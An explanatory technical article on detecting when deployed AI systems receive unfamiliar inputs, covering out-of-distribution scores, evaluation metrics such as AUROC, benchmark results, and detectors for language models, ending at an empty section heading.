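# Detecting When Deployed AI Systems Are Unprepared for Their Inputs

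## What it means for an AI system to be unprepared for an input

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories. Suppose engineers train one only on photographs of cats and dogs, and someone then shows it a picture of an airplane. The program must answer either "cat" or "dog", and it may do so with high confidence. Li, Lu and colleagues point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that the program can be this confident whenever the airplane has some of the features that distinguish cats from dogs, even if it looks little like either animal.

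The last step of a typical classifier, called softmax, turns one raw number per category into a probability by raising *e* to the power of each number and dividing each result by their total. The probabilities always add up to 100%, which leaves no share for "neither". If a classifier with only the categories "cat" and "dog" is given an image of an airplane, and its raw number for "dog" is three higher than the one for "cat", it outputs "dog" at 95%.

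Deployed systems regularly receive inputs that are unfamiliar in milder ways than the airplane, such as scans from another hospital's machine, road markings in another city, or speech in another accent. A diagnostic is any method that warns people not to rely on the system's output, either for one input or for a stream of inputs. It might check a camera image before the model runs, compute a score from the model's probabilities, or compare several answers to the same question.

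### Three problems that come apart

In the airplane case, the input is unfamiliar, the answer may be overconfident, and the correct answer is not among the classifier's possible outputs. Each of these problems can also occur alone.

An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, input is one unlike the system's training data. A system can still handle such an input correctly. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) progressively brightened images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. At the strongest setting, the classifier's accuracy had dropped from 94% to 38%, but it still labeled one washed-out cat in their examples correctly.

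A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right. This can happen on ordinary inputs, as when a model answers 1,000 ordinary questions at 95% confidence and gets 800 right. A few confident mistakes don't prove overconfidence, because even a perfectly calibrated model, one whose confidence matches its accuracy, gets a fifth of its 80% answers wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that a classifier which erred on 5% of CIFAR-10 test images gave those wrong answers an average probability of 80%. Showing that this classifier was overconfident would require counting its right answers too. A clearer case, in which the input was also unfamiliar, is a classifier of handwritten digits that they tested on random noise. It gave its answers an average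 probability of 91%, though there was no digit to identify.

A knowledge gap is a fact or subject that a model cannot produce however often someone asks. For example, a user might ask a language model, in ordinary English, who ran the post office of a particular village in 1911. If the model replies that it doesn't know, it has a knowledge gap, even though the input isn't unusual and the model isn't overconfident. Real cases are harder to classify. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recounts a dialogue from the early days of ChatGPT in which the chatbot named the peregrine falcon as the fastest marine mammal, switched to the sailfish, and then went back to the falcon. Neither is a mammal. One dialogue cannot show whether the model lacked the fact or would have produced it on another try.

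Separating these problems matters because a method that works on one can be useless on another. For example, comparing inputs with the training data would not flag the post office question, because its wording is ordinary.

### Stated conditions, training data and model scope

A second division, from *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), sorts inputs by three sets. The operational design domain is the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. For software that finds the runway in a landing aircraft's camera image, these might include clear daylight and a fully visible runway. The training distribution covers inputs of the kind the training data came from. The model scope is the set of inputs the model gets right. Guérin and colleagues, who introduced the idea, define it as every input x for which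 f(x) = Ω(x), where f(x) is the model's answer and Ω(x) is the true answer. Any other input is called out-of-model-scope. Retraining the model changes its scope but not its operational design domain.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates a similar scheme with a traffic-sign reader built for cars sold in Europe. A Chinese sign falls outside the reader's stated conditions, and nobody claimed that the reader would cope with it. A rare European sign that appears in only a handful of training images is inside the conditions but unfamiliar, and the model may well misread it. A stop sign crusted with snow is also unfamiliar if the conditions allow for snow but the training images had none. If the model reads it correctly anyway, the input is still within the model's scope, and a warning would be an unnecessary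 interruption. Finally, the model may fail on a familiar sign, one with ample training images, because the engineers tuned the training settings for the best overall score and the model never learned that sign.

The last kind is not unusual. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) notes that even the training set usually contains examples that the trained classifier gets wrong.

Each kind of problem requires a different check. Before the model runs, simple rules on position, time of day or weather can detect a breach of the stated conditions, often with the help of other sensors, and a comparison with the training data can detect unfamiliar inputs. Errors on familiar inputs can't be detected from the input alone, so a diagnostic has to examine what the model computes or outputs. Dario and colleagues applied all three checks in sequence in a runway-detection experiment.

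Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution inside the operational design domain because engineers are supposed to collect data that match the stated conditions, but only 64% of the training images in their own runway dataset did. The edge of the training distribution is also blurry. In the brightening experiment, accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%, with no clear point at which the images became unfamiliar. Model scope is precisely defined, but nobody can map it in advance because that would require knowing the right answer to every possible input.

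Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary either. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, call an input out-of-model-scope when the model has not picked out enough task-relevant features in it, such as runway edges. That is one possible cause of error, whereas the wider definition covers errors from any cause.

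### Kinds of shift and kinds of uncertainty

Inputs can become unfamiliar in two ways. The first is covariate shift, in which p(x), the frequency of each kind of input, changes while p(y|x), the probability that y is the right answer to x, stays the same. The inputs look different, but the same answers are correct. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, when every dog in the training data sat in front of grass. Another example is a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The cause can be as simple as a worn camera mounting, or a temperature module that reports Celsius to a system built for Fahrenheit.

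In a semantic shift, the content of the input is new, as when the cat-and-dog classifier is shown a fox. Tamang and colleagues express this as a change in p(y|x). Researchers often call the fox a "near" case and the airplane a "far" one because the fox more closely resembles the known categories.

The two shifts call for different responses. After a semantic shift, the classifier has no correct label to give, so every such input is out of scope and a warning is always justified. A classifier could still give the right answer after a covariate shift, and Li and colleagues argue that developers will often do better to make the model handle another hospital's images than to have it flag them all. But nobody can verify from the inputs alone that a shift is merely covariate. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) calls the assumption untestable and warns that relying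 on it can lead to silent failures, because a deployed system receives many inputs but few or no correct answers to compare its outputs with.

Uncertainty divides along a different line. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Irreducible uncertainty (the literature also says "aleatoric") lies in the input: a photograph may be so blurred that no amount of training would reveal whether it shows a cat or a dog. One way to tell them apart is to train several models on the same task and compare their answers. The total uncertainty of the averaged answer, measured as entropy, equals the average entropy of the individual models plus a term for how much they disagree:

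total uncertainty = irreducible uncertainty + epistemic uncertainty

Suppose the models' average prediction is 50% cat and 50% dog, which is one bit of entropy. If every model predicts 50–50, the whole bit counts as irreducible uncertainty, attributed to ambiguity in the picture. If half the models assign 100% to cat and half assign 100% to dog, the whole bit is epistemic because it comes from disagreement between the models.

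Epistemic uncertainty does not measure how unfamiliar an input is. For models trained to tell cats from dogs, epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty both concern only the choice between those two labels. If all the models confidently agree that an airplane is a dog, both uncertainties are small. Li and colleagues add that training on more photographs of cats and dogs would shrink the models' disagreement towards zero, but would not change how often airplanes appear as inputs.

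### How to judge a diagnostic

Most diagnostics give each input a score and flag the input if its score passes a threshold. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. The invented counts below describe one diagnostic at two thresholds, on 1,000 inputs of which 200 are bad and 800 are good. Higher scores mean worse inputs.

| Threshold | Bad, flagged | Bad, missed | Good, flagged | Good, accepted |
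|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 120 | 40 | 760 |
| Low | 160 | 40 | 200 | 600 |

Sensitivity is the share of bad inputs that the diagnostic flags, which is 40% at the high threshold and 80% at the low one. Specificity is the share of good inputs that it doesn't flag, which is 95% at the high threshold and 75% at the low one. Neither figure means much alone, since a diagnostic that flags every input has perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

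Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare diagnostics without first choosing a threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of good inputs wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen bad input gets a higher (worse) score than a randomly chosen good one. If two bad inputs score 9 and 4 and two good ones score 5 and 1, the bad input scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

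A deployed system, however, has to run at one threshold. A common convention is to set it so that 95% of good inputs pass, then report the share of bad inputs that also pass. (Papers often call this share FPR@95, for "false positive rate", because they count acceptance as the positive result.) The high threshold in the table meets this condition but misses 120 of the 200 bad inputs, or 60%. Yet joining the table's two points into a rough curve gives an AUROC of about 0.8, which seems fairly good. The table's miss rate is invented, but Li and colleagues found an average above 60% for a family of widely used scores across 14 image models. The convention is appealing partly because engineers setting a threshold usually have plenty of good inputs and few or no examples of the bad ones to come.

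When bad inputs are rarer, a larger share of warnings are false alarms. If only 20 inputs in 10,000 are bad, a diagnostic set at the high threshold, with 40% sensitivity and 95% specificity, flags 8 bad inputs and 499 good ones, so more than 98% of its warnings are false alarms. The AUROC stays the same. Hendrycks and Gimpel caution that AUROC is a poor guide when good and bad inputs differ greatly in number, and they report a second measure that takes the proportions into account.

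How well a detector performs also depends on whether the evaluator wants it to catch unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested both, using the same score on a program trained on *Wall Street Journal* text to label parts of speech. The score had an AUROC of 0.96 for spotting the program's mistakes, but 0.61, not far above guessing, for telling weblog text from newspaper text.

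### Where the idea came from

The option to withhold an answer is much older than today's neural networks. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces it to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on machines that recognise written characters. Chow's later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), describes a reject as a pattern that the machine sets aside for a rescan or for a person to inspect, and notes that the machine would have classified some of these patterns correctly. His rule rejects a pattern when its most probable category is not probable enough, which assumes that every pattern belongs to a known category. The rule can therefore handle a smudged letter, but it makes no provision for an input outside those categories, such as an image of an airplane. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) accordingly distinguishes rejection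 for ambiguity from rejection for novelty.

In June 2016, Amodei and colleagues listed robustness to changed conditions among the open problems of AI safety. They described speech recognisers trained on clean recordings that were confidently wrong on noisy ones, and imagined an office-cleaning robot that had never encountered a pet and tried to wash one with soap. They wanted systems that often perform well under new conditions and can also detect when they are performing badly, so that they can act cautiously or ask a person. A few months later, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed a simple first method for neural networks, which uses the highest softmax probability as a score and treats a low score as a warning. They tested it on images, text and speech. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution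 detection" and describes the method as a baseline that was still not trivial to beat five years later.

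## How detectors score unfamiliar inputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline uses only the probabilities that a classifier already outputs. Later detectors use the raw scores behind those probabilities, the network's internal features, the disagreement between several networks, or the input itself. These detectors differ in how much they store, how much computation they add, and which unfamiliar inputs they miss.

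### Scores from the model's output

A logit is the raw number that a classifier computes for one category before softmax. If the logits are z₁ to z_K, the maximum softmax probability is:

max softmax(x) = max_k exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The score requires no stored data and no extra training, and it adds almost nothing to the running cost.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a classifier with three categories produces the logits (4, 1, 0) for one image and (9, 6, 5) for another. Adding five to every logit changes nothing after softmax, so both images get a top probability of about 0.94. But the overall size of the logits can be informative, because classifiers often produce larger ones for images of the kind they trained on. The energy score, which dates from 2020, keeps this information:

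energy(x) = −log Σ_k exp(z_k)

The logarithm of the sum is about 4.07 for (4, 1, 0) and 9.07 for (9, 6, 5), so the energies are −4.07 and −9.07. Higher energy suggests an unfamiliar input. A detector with a threshold of −6 would flag the first image and accept the second, although both have the same softmax score. A simpler variant uses the largest logit, which is 4 for the first image and 9 for the second.

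Several methods alter the network's internal activations before scoring. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang and Xiao, 2026) lists ReAct, which clips activations; ASH, which prunes and rescales them; and SCALE, which only rescales them. These methods also need little computation, but they depend on how activations behave in a particular kind of network.

### Distances from the training data

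Just before it computes logits, a network represents the input as a list of numbers, its features. If training images form clusters in this feature space, an unfamiliar image may land far from all of them. To use the Mahalanobis distance, engineers run the training images through the network once and record the average feature vector μ_c of each category, along with a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the features vary together. The score for a new input with features e(x) is its squared distance to the nearest category average:

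d²(x) = min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the training data vary more. For example, suppose a category is centred on (0, 0), with a variance of 100 in the first feature, a variance of 1 in the second, and no correlation. The points (10, 0) and (0, 10) are equally far from the centre in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 100/100 = 1 and 100/1 = 100, because (10, 0) is one standard deviation from the centre and (0, 10) is ten standard deviations from it.

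This scaling can matter a great deal. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, compared the two distances on vectors representing 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts. Ordinary distance from the safe average separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.94 for Mahalanobis distance.

The Mahalanobis formula assumes that each category's features form a roughly elliptical cloud, and that all the clouds have the same shape. Nearest-neighbour detectors drop this assumption. They keep the training features and score a new input by its distance to the closest ones, which takes more storage. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has 2,048 features in its last layer before the logits, and its usual training set, ImageNet-1K, has about 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The Mahalanobis averages and covariance take up about 6 million numbers. A nearest-neighbour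 detector that keeps the features of every training image stores about 2.6 billion, and someone has to maintain a searchable index of them as the data change.

In *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) group similar training images within each category and record each group's minimum and maximum for every monitored quantity inside the network. One version of their score counts how many of a new input's quantities fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting group in its predicted category. An input scores zero if all its quantities fall within that group's ranges.

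Engineers can apply the same minimum-and-maximum check to the raw input, before any network runs. If the average brightness of the training images lies between 60 and 190 on a scale of 0 to 255, a rule can flag every frame outside that range. A similar rule on indoor temperature would catch the module that reports Celsius to a system built for Fahrenheit, because a reading of 20 would be far too low for a room. Such rules need very little computation, and anyone can see why one fired. They are poor at detecting new content, because a photograph of an airplane can be as bright as one of a cat. Separate rules also miss odd combinations. For example, a frame with midday brightness and a timestamp of 2 a.m. passes both the brightness check and the clock check.

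### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

An ensemble consists of several copies of the same network, each trained from a different random starting point. Engineers run every copy on the input and average the predictions. For M models, the split of total uncertainty into an irreducible and an epistemic part is:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + I

Here p_m is the prediction of model m, p̄ is the average prediction, and H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p is entropy in bits. The epistemic part, I, is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of model.

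Suppose one model gives 90% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", and another gives the reverse. The average prediction is 50–50, which has a total entropy of 1 bit. Each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the other 0.53 bits come from disagreement. If both models had given 90% to "cat", the total would be 0.47 bits and the disagreement zero. A detector can use either the total or the disagreement as its score.

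An ensemble of five networks takes about five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Bayesian methods generalise ensembles by treating a network's weights as uncertain and averaging over many plausible settings, and some versions reduce the computation by doing this only for the last layer. Li and colleagues tested a last-layer version on a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the range of plausible weights narrowed and detection worsened, approaching that of a single ordinary network. Disagreement between models is therefore most useful where training data are scarce, and a well-resourced developer may gain little from the extra computation.

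### Density models and their puzzle

Engineers can train a density model on familiar inputs, without labels, to estimate p(x), the probability density of each input, and then flag inputs with a low value. This seems to be the most direct solution, but Li and colleagues note, citing several studies, that such models can assign higher densities to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones.

Part of the explanation is that the point of highest density can be very different from a typical sample. Consider a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution in 1,024 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each. Almost all random samples lie about √1024 = 32 units from the centre, because 1,024 small deviations add up. Yet the density is highest at the centre, where it is e⁵¹² times higher than at that distance. An input close to the centre would therefore be very unusual, but a density model would score it as more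 likely than any real example. Ganguly and colleagues found this pattern in practice when they measured the distances of 10,000 safe text vectors from their average. The distances closely followed the curve that theory predicts for 1,024 dimensions.

Whether an input came from a different distribution also depends on how probable it would be under that distribution, which p(x) does not measure. Li and colleagues give an example with a single number as the input, in which familiar values follow a Gaussian centred on 0, unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, and both have a variance of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags values far from 0 on either side, including very low ones that are nearly always familiar. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, gives lower likelihoods to higher values and so ranks the inputs correctly, with an AUROC approaching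 0.92. Improving a density model can therefore make it a worse detector. Li and colleagues found the same effect with real image features, where deliberately degrading the density model steadily improved detection.

### Training with examples of outliers

The methods so far learn only from familiar inputs. Outlier exposure adds a collection of other images during training and teaches the classifier to be unsure about them:

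loss = CE(f(x), y) + α · CE(f(x′), uniform)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a wrong or low-confidence prediction. The first term covers familiar images x with their correct labels y. The second covers outliers x′, for which a ten-category classifier should assign 10% probability to each category. α sets how much the outliers count. After training, engineers can use the ordinary softmax score, which requires no extra computation when the system runs.

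Li and colleagues applied this to a small network trained on CIFAR-10. Detection improved on most test sets with new kinds of content, but not on handwritten digits, which looked very different from the natural photographs in the outlier collection. The training also reduced the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images, and by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. For a system that will be used with new cameras or in new weather, this loss of accuracy could easily outweigh the benefit of better warnings.

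Another option is to add an explicit "something else" category. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "something else" examples. It handled bottles and cans well, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice.

Newer methods use language models to suggest what outliers might be. They build on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images, which can measure how well a photograph matches a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Also You Need*, have a multimodal language model propose labels for things that might appear but fall outside the known classes. Their score is the highest probability among the known labels minus a quarter of the highest probability among the proposed ones. On classifiers of birds, cars, food and pets, tested with very different images, the average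 AUROC was 0.9956. The largest-logit score on CLIP had already reached 0.9954, so these easy cases left almost no room for improvement.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Positive and Negative Prompt Supervision Using Large Language Models* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses the boundaries between similar categories with phrases such as "a photo of a wolf, which has no striped fur". It reports AUROC gains of 1 to 4 percentage points over the best earlier method when the familiar images come from CIFAR-100, a collection with 100 categories.

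### Results on image benchmarks

Researchers usually test these methods by pairing a familiar dataset with several unfamiliar ones. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes an easy way to do this with a single dataset, by leaving some categories out of training and using them as the unfamiliar inputs. The most widely used benchmark is OpenOOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) introduced its current version, with results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K. This version reports near and far cases separately. The near sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, contain categories that resemble ImageNet's own. The far sets contain textures, wildlife photographs and a broad mix of other images.

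Yahiaoui and colleagues collected results on this benchmark in March 2026. The table gives the average AUROC for two networks trained on ImageNet-1K, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 is an image model that uses the transformer design, as language models do. The bounding-box row shows the variant of their own method with the best near results.

| Score | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far |
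|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| ASH | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Bounding boxes | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Near cases are much harder. SCALE has the best ResNet-50 result that Yahiaoui and colleagues list, scoring 0.81 on near sets and 0.97 on far ones. When the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar images pass, SCALE misses 60% of the near images and 17% of the far ones. Image-and-text models also show this gap. The CLIP-based method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) misses 18% of the texture images but 61% of those in NINCO.

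The methods also rank very differently on the two networks. ASH is among the best scores on ResNet-50 but close to guessing on ViT-B/16, while Mahalanobis distance goes from worst to nearly best. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) attributes such effects partly to differences in activation patterns between network families. To isolate the effect of training, that study ran 21 detectors on 56 differently trained versions of ResNet-50. A team therefore can't pick a detector from a leaderboard without trying it on its own model.

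A detector's performance also depends on which unfamiliar images it is tested on. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, a version of the Mahalanobis score that combines several layers had an AUROC of 0.99 for handwritten digits and 0.52 for photographs of places. Images that differ more from the familiar data aren't always easier to detect. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the softmax score had an AUROC of 0.78 on the far sets and 0.80 on the near ones.

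Wang and Xiao tried to improve a detector by moving each input's features towards the nearest familiar category, which should make familiar images look more familiar. But the move can also make unfamiliar images look more familiar, and AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a familiar image rises from 5 to 6 on a familiarity score while an unfamiliar one rises from 4 to 7, the pair is now in the wrong order. One version of their rule improved AUROC on the data set aside for tuning but consistently reduced it on the benchmarks.

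These tests also mostly measure how well a detector spots new categories. *OpenOOD v1.5* adds a "full-spectrum" setting that is closer to what a deployed system faces, because it also tests how the system handles familiar categories whose appearance has changed.

### What changes for language models

Most image detectors assume a fixed list of categories and a known training set, but a general-purpose language model has neither. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model's training data are often proprietary and so broad that clearly unfamiliar text is hard to find. Training also happens in several phases, so it isn't obvious which data should count as the training distribution. Researchers therefore choose a narrower reference, such as the data used to fine-tune a model for one task or a collection of acceptable requests.

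Zhang (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from:

score(x) = log p_tuned(x) − log p_base(x)

A high score means fine-tuning made the text more likely, which suggests the text resembles the fine-tuning data. The base model provides a comparison with text from elsewhere, which a single density model lacks. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on customer questions. A long question about mortgages might have a log-likelihood of −60 under the base model and −45 under the tuned one, for a score of +15. A short question about football might have −18 and −20, for a score of −2. The tuned model's likelihood alone would rank the football question as more familiar because it is shorter.

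Zhang tested the ratio on near and far topics, spam, and questions outside a specialised system's subject. The method needs no further training if both models are available, but both must process every input. Ganguly and colleagues consider this prohibitively expensive and object that the method assumes the base model covers every kind of anomaly.

#### Pooling token features: AP-OOD

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute a feature vector for each. The simplest way to apply Mahalanobis distance is to average these vectors and measure how far the average lies from that of the training texts. Hofmann and colleagues give a toy example in which averaging hides an anomaly. Each familiar text has one token vector near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while each unfamiliar text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The averages are all close to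 (0, 0), so the distance can't separate unfamiliar texts from familiar ones.

Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with weighted ones. It learns a set of directions w_j in feature space. For each direction, it gives more weight to the tokens that align with it and computes a weighted average of the text, z̄_j. It does the same for the whole training collection to get μ_j, then adds up the squared differences:

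d²(text) = Σ_j (w_j · z̄_j − w_j · μ_j)²

If the weights are all equal and there are as many directions as features, this reduces to ordinary Mahalanobis distance. Training adjusts the directions, but not the language model, so that familiar texts have small distances. A penalty stops the directions from shrinking to zero.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the detector AP-OOD on PEGASUS, a summarisation model fine-tuned on BBC articles. Such models can fail badly on news from other outlets. The researchers cite an earlier finding that a BBC-trained summariser, given CNN articles, often produced only "All images are copyrighted". They fitted AP-OOD to 100,000 familiar texts, without any examples of outliers, and gave it the same number of parameters as the Mahalanobis method. They then measured how many unfamiliar texts it missed when it accepted 95% of familiar ones.

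| Score on the input text | Missed, CNN and Daily Mail articles | Missed, average of four sources |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 99% | 61% |
| Mahalanobis | 92% | 40% |
| Deep SVDD | 74% | 28% |
| AP-OOD | 13% | 5% |

Deep SVDD trains a small network to map familiar inputs close to a single point. The other three sources were articles from 38 news publishers, Reddit posts, and casual dialogues. The dialogues are so unlike BBC news that even the Mahalanobis score missed only 0.2% of them. AP-OOD's main gain was on the articles from other news publishers, which are more like BBC news.

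A model's own confidence can be a poor guide to whether a text is familiar. In the same experiment, perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the words it writes, had an average AUROC of 0.64. On CNN and Daily Mail articles it had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than guessing. A good summary can take many forms, so a model may assign low probability to its words even when the article is familiar. Perplexity was competitive in English-to-French translation, where the source sentence leaves less freedom in wording, but no method did well there. AP-OOD had the best average, and it still missed 70% of unfamiliar texts when it used output features and 75% when it used input features.

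AP-OOD adds far less computation than running the summariser's encoder. But its main tests used specialised models with known training data, and the evidence for general-purpose models comes from a check with Pythia-160M, which is tiny by current standards. Hofmann and colleagues leave large language models to future work.

#### Learning what acceptable text looks like: Trust the Typical

Ganguly and colleagues' method, T3, learns from a collection of acceptable requests and flags any that look different, so it needs neither examples of harmful requests nor knowledge of what the language model was trained on. It is meant to detect requests outside the intended use, not wrong answers.

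T3 uses about 40,000 safe prompts from three public collections. Three encoder models each turn every prompt into a vector. T3 draws a ball around each safe prompt, just large enough to contain its *k* nearest safe neighbours. Two features of a new prompt record whether it falls inside any of these balls, and how many. T3 also draws a ball around the new prompt, whose size depends on the other prompts under test. Two more features record whether any safe examples fall inside this ball, and what share of them do. These four features, computed for each of the three encoders, give twelve numbers per prompt. A simple statistical model, fitted only to safe prompts, converts these numbers into an anomaly score.

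Ganguly and colleagues set the threshold to catch 95% of harmful prompts and counted false alarms on safe ones. On OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, the better of the two versions of their detector, T3, flagged 2% of safe prompts. That is about 26 times fewer than the 52% they report for Perspective API, a commercial toxicity filter. They claim a 37-fold improvement, but they compare T3 with DuoGuard, which flagged 75% and which they call the best competitor. On another collection, Civil Comments, Perspective API did slightly better than T3, flagging 14% of safe prompts compared with 17%.

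The largest gains may be inflated because the harmful examples came from each benchmark, while the safe ones came from T3's own kind of data, mostly instructions to a chatbot. A detector could score well partly by telling social media posts from instructions. Results on harmful requests are more mixed. On AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions, T3 had 16% false alarms, compared with 67% for the best specialised filter. On XSTest, another set of prompts, T3's AUROC was at most 0.68, while DuoGuard's reached 0.84.

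T3 detected harmful requests rewritten as innocent questions from a student, with an AUROC of 0.98. But neither T3 nor any other method did much better than guessing on pairs of preferred and rejected chatbot replies from an Anthropic dataset. The two replies in a pair often differ by only a few words, and the preferred ones also contain profanity, so the "safe" examples include much of what the detector should flag.

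T3 adds a modest amount of running time. Ganguly and colleagues built it into vLLM, a program for serving language models, and checked the output every 20 tokens as the model wrote it. This added 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and about 6% for 5,000. T3 also needs few examples. It reached an AUROC of around 0.90 on many tests after learning from 1,000 safe prompts.

The methods separated familiar from unfamiliar text most easily when acceptable use was defined narrowly. When the familiar text was mathematics problems and the unfamiliar text was about philosophy, literature or cooking, nearly all of them did extremely well, including simple ones that had failed on toxic language.

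## Why an unfamiliar input is not the same as a failure

Engineers who deploy a detector of unfamiliar inputs usually assume that it can recognise them, and that these are the inputs the model fails on. Li and colleagues dispute the first assumption, and Guérin and colleagues dispute the second.

### What features and confidence measure

A detector that flags an airplane shown to a cat-and-dog classifier has to determine whether the image came from a different distribution than the training data. Li and colleagues argue that no score computed from an ordinary classifier measures this. Distance in feature space measures how unusual the network's internal representation is, while softmax and energy scores measure how clearly one of the known labels fits. All of these can look normal for an image unlike anything in the training data, because the network is trained only to tell the known categories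 apart.

In one demonstration, a small image network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy. When the network was then shown dogs, Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. A network can tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning any feature that distinguishes cats from dogs, so its features for dogs overlapped with those for cats.

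Networks trained on more categories learn more features, but some unfamiliar images still produce features similar to those of familiar ones. To measure how many, Li and colleagues took networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories and fitted an "oracle" to their features. The oracle was a linear classifier trained on images labeled as familiar or unfamiliar, which a real detector would not have. It still made errors on new images, especially those from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from categories outside the 1,000. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible because no feature-based score can separate two images that have the same features. But their oracle was linear, and a more flexible classifier might have separated some of the images it got wrong.

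Mahalanobis distance did worse than the oracle, largely because it counts deviations in many directions that are irrelevant to the unfamiliar images being tested. When Li and colleagues kept only the combinations of features that worked best for a particular unfamiliar set, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But those combinations did not carry over to other sets. For one network, the 32 chosen for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at spotting textures and wildlife. An engineer would therefore need to know which unfamiliar images to expect before choosing the combinations.

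A model's confidence can be low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones. A familiar photograph may show objects from several known categories, so that no single label clearly fits. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with unfamiliar images from ImageNet-OOD, confidence scores separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Conversely, a small network trained on cars and trucks labeled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labeled real trucks.

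These failures were common in larger tests. Li and colleagues tested four confidence-based scores across 14 image models, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. All four scores missed more than 60% of unfamiliar images, averaged over three collections.

They also tested BART, a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It was right on 96% of familiar sentence pairs. At the same kind of threshold, the scores failed to flag 95% to 96% of pairs based on image captions and 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia. (The Wikipedia range comes from the paper's results table, but its main text gives more than 92%.) The caption pairs use the same three labels as the training data, so BART may have answered many of them correctly, in which case failing to flag them did no harm.

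### Why more data and outlier training don't solve the problem

Epistemic uncertainty concerns only the choice between known labels, so more training data can make it a worse warning of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a classifier reduces each photograph to one number and learns a cutoff between cats and dogs. Uncertainty about the cutoff typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training photographs, so 100 times as many photographs reduce it to a tenth. Plausible classifiers then agree on the label for almost every input, including an airplane whose number is far from the cutoff.

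This is why detection got worse with more training data when Li and colleagues tested a Bayesian last layer. Their test varied only the last layer, so it is weaker evidence about ensembles of whole networks, whose members can also learn different features.

Outlier exposure has a different drawback. Li and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects whose appearance had changed. The classifier learns to be uncertain about outliers, and that uncertainty can extend to these objects. For example, a cat photographed with a new camera may resemble some of the outliers more than it resembles the cats in the training data.

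### When a detector can learn from familiar data alone

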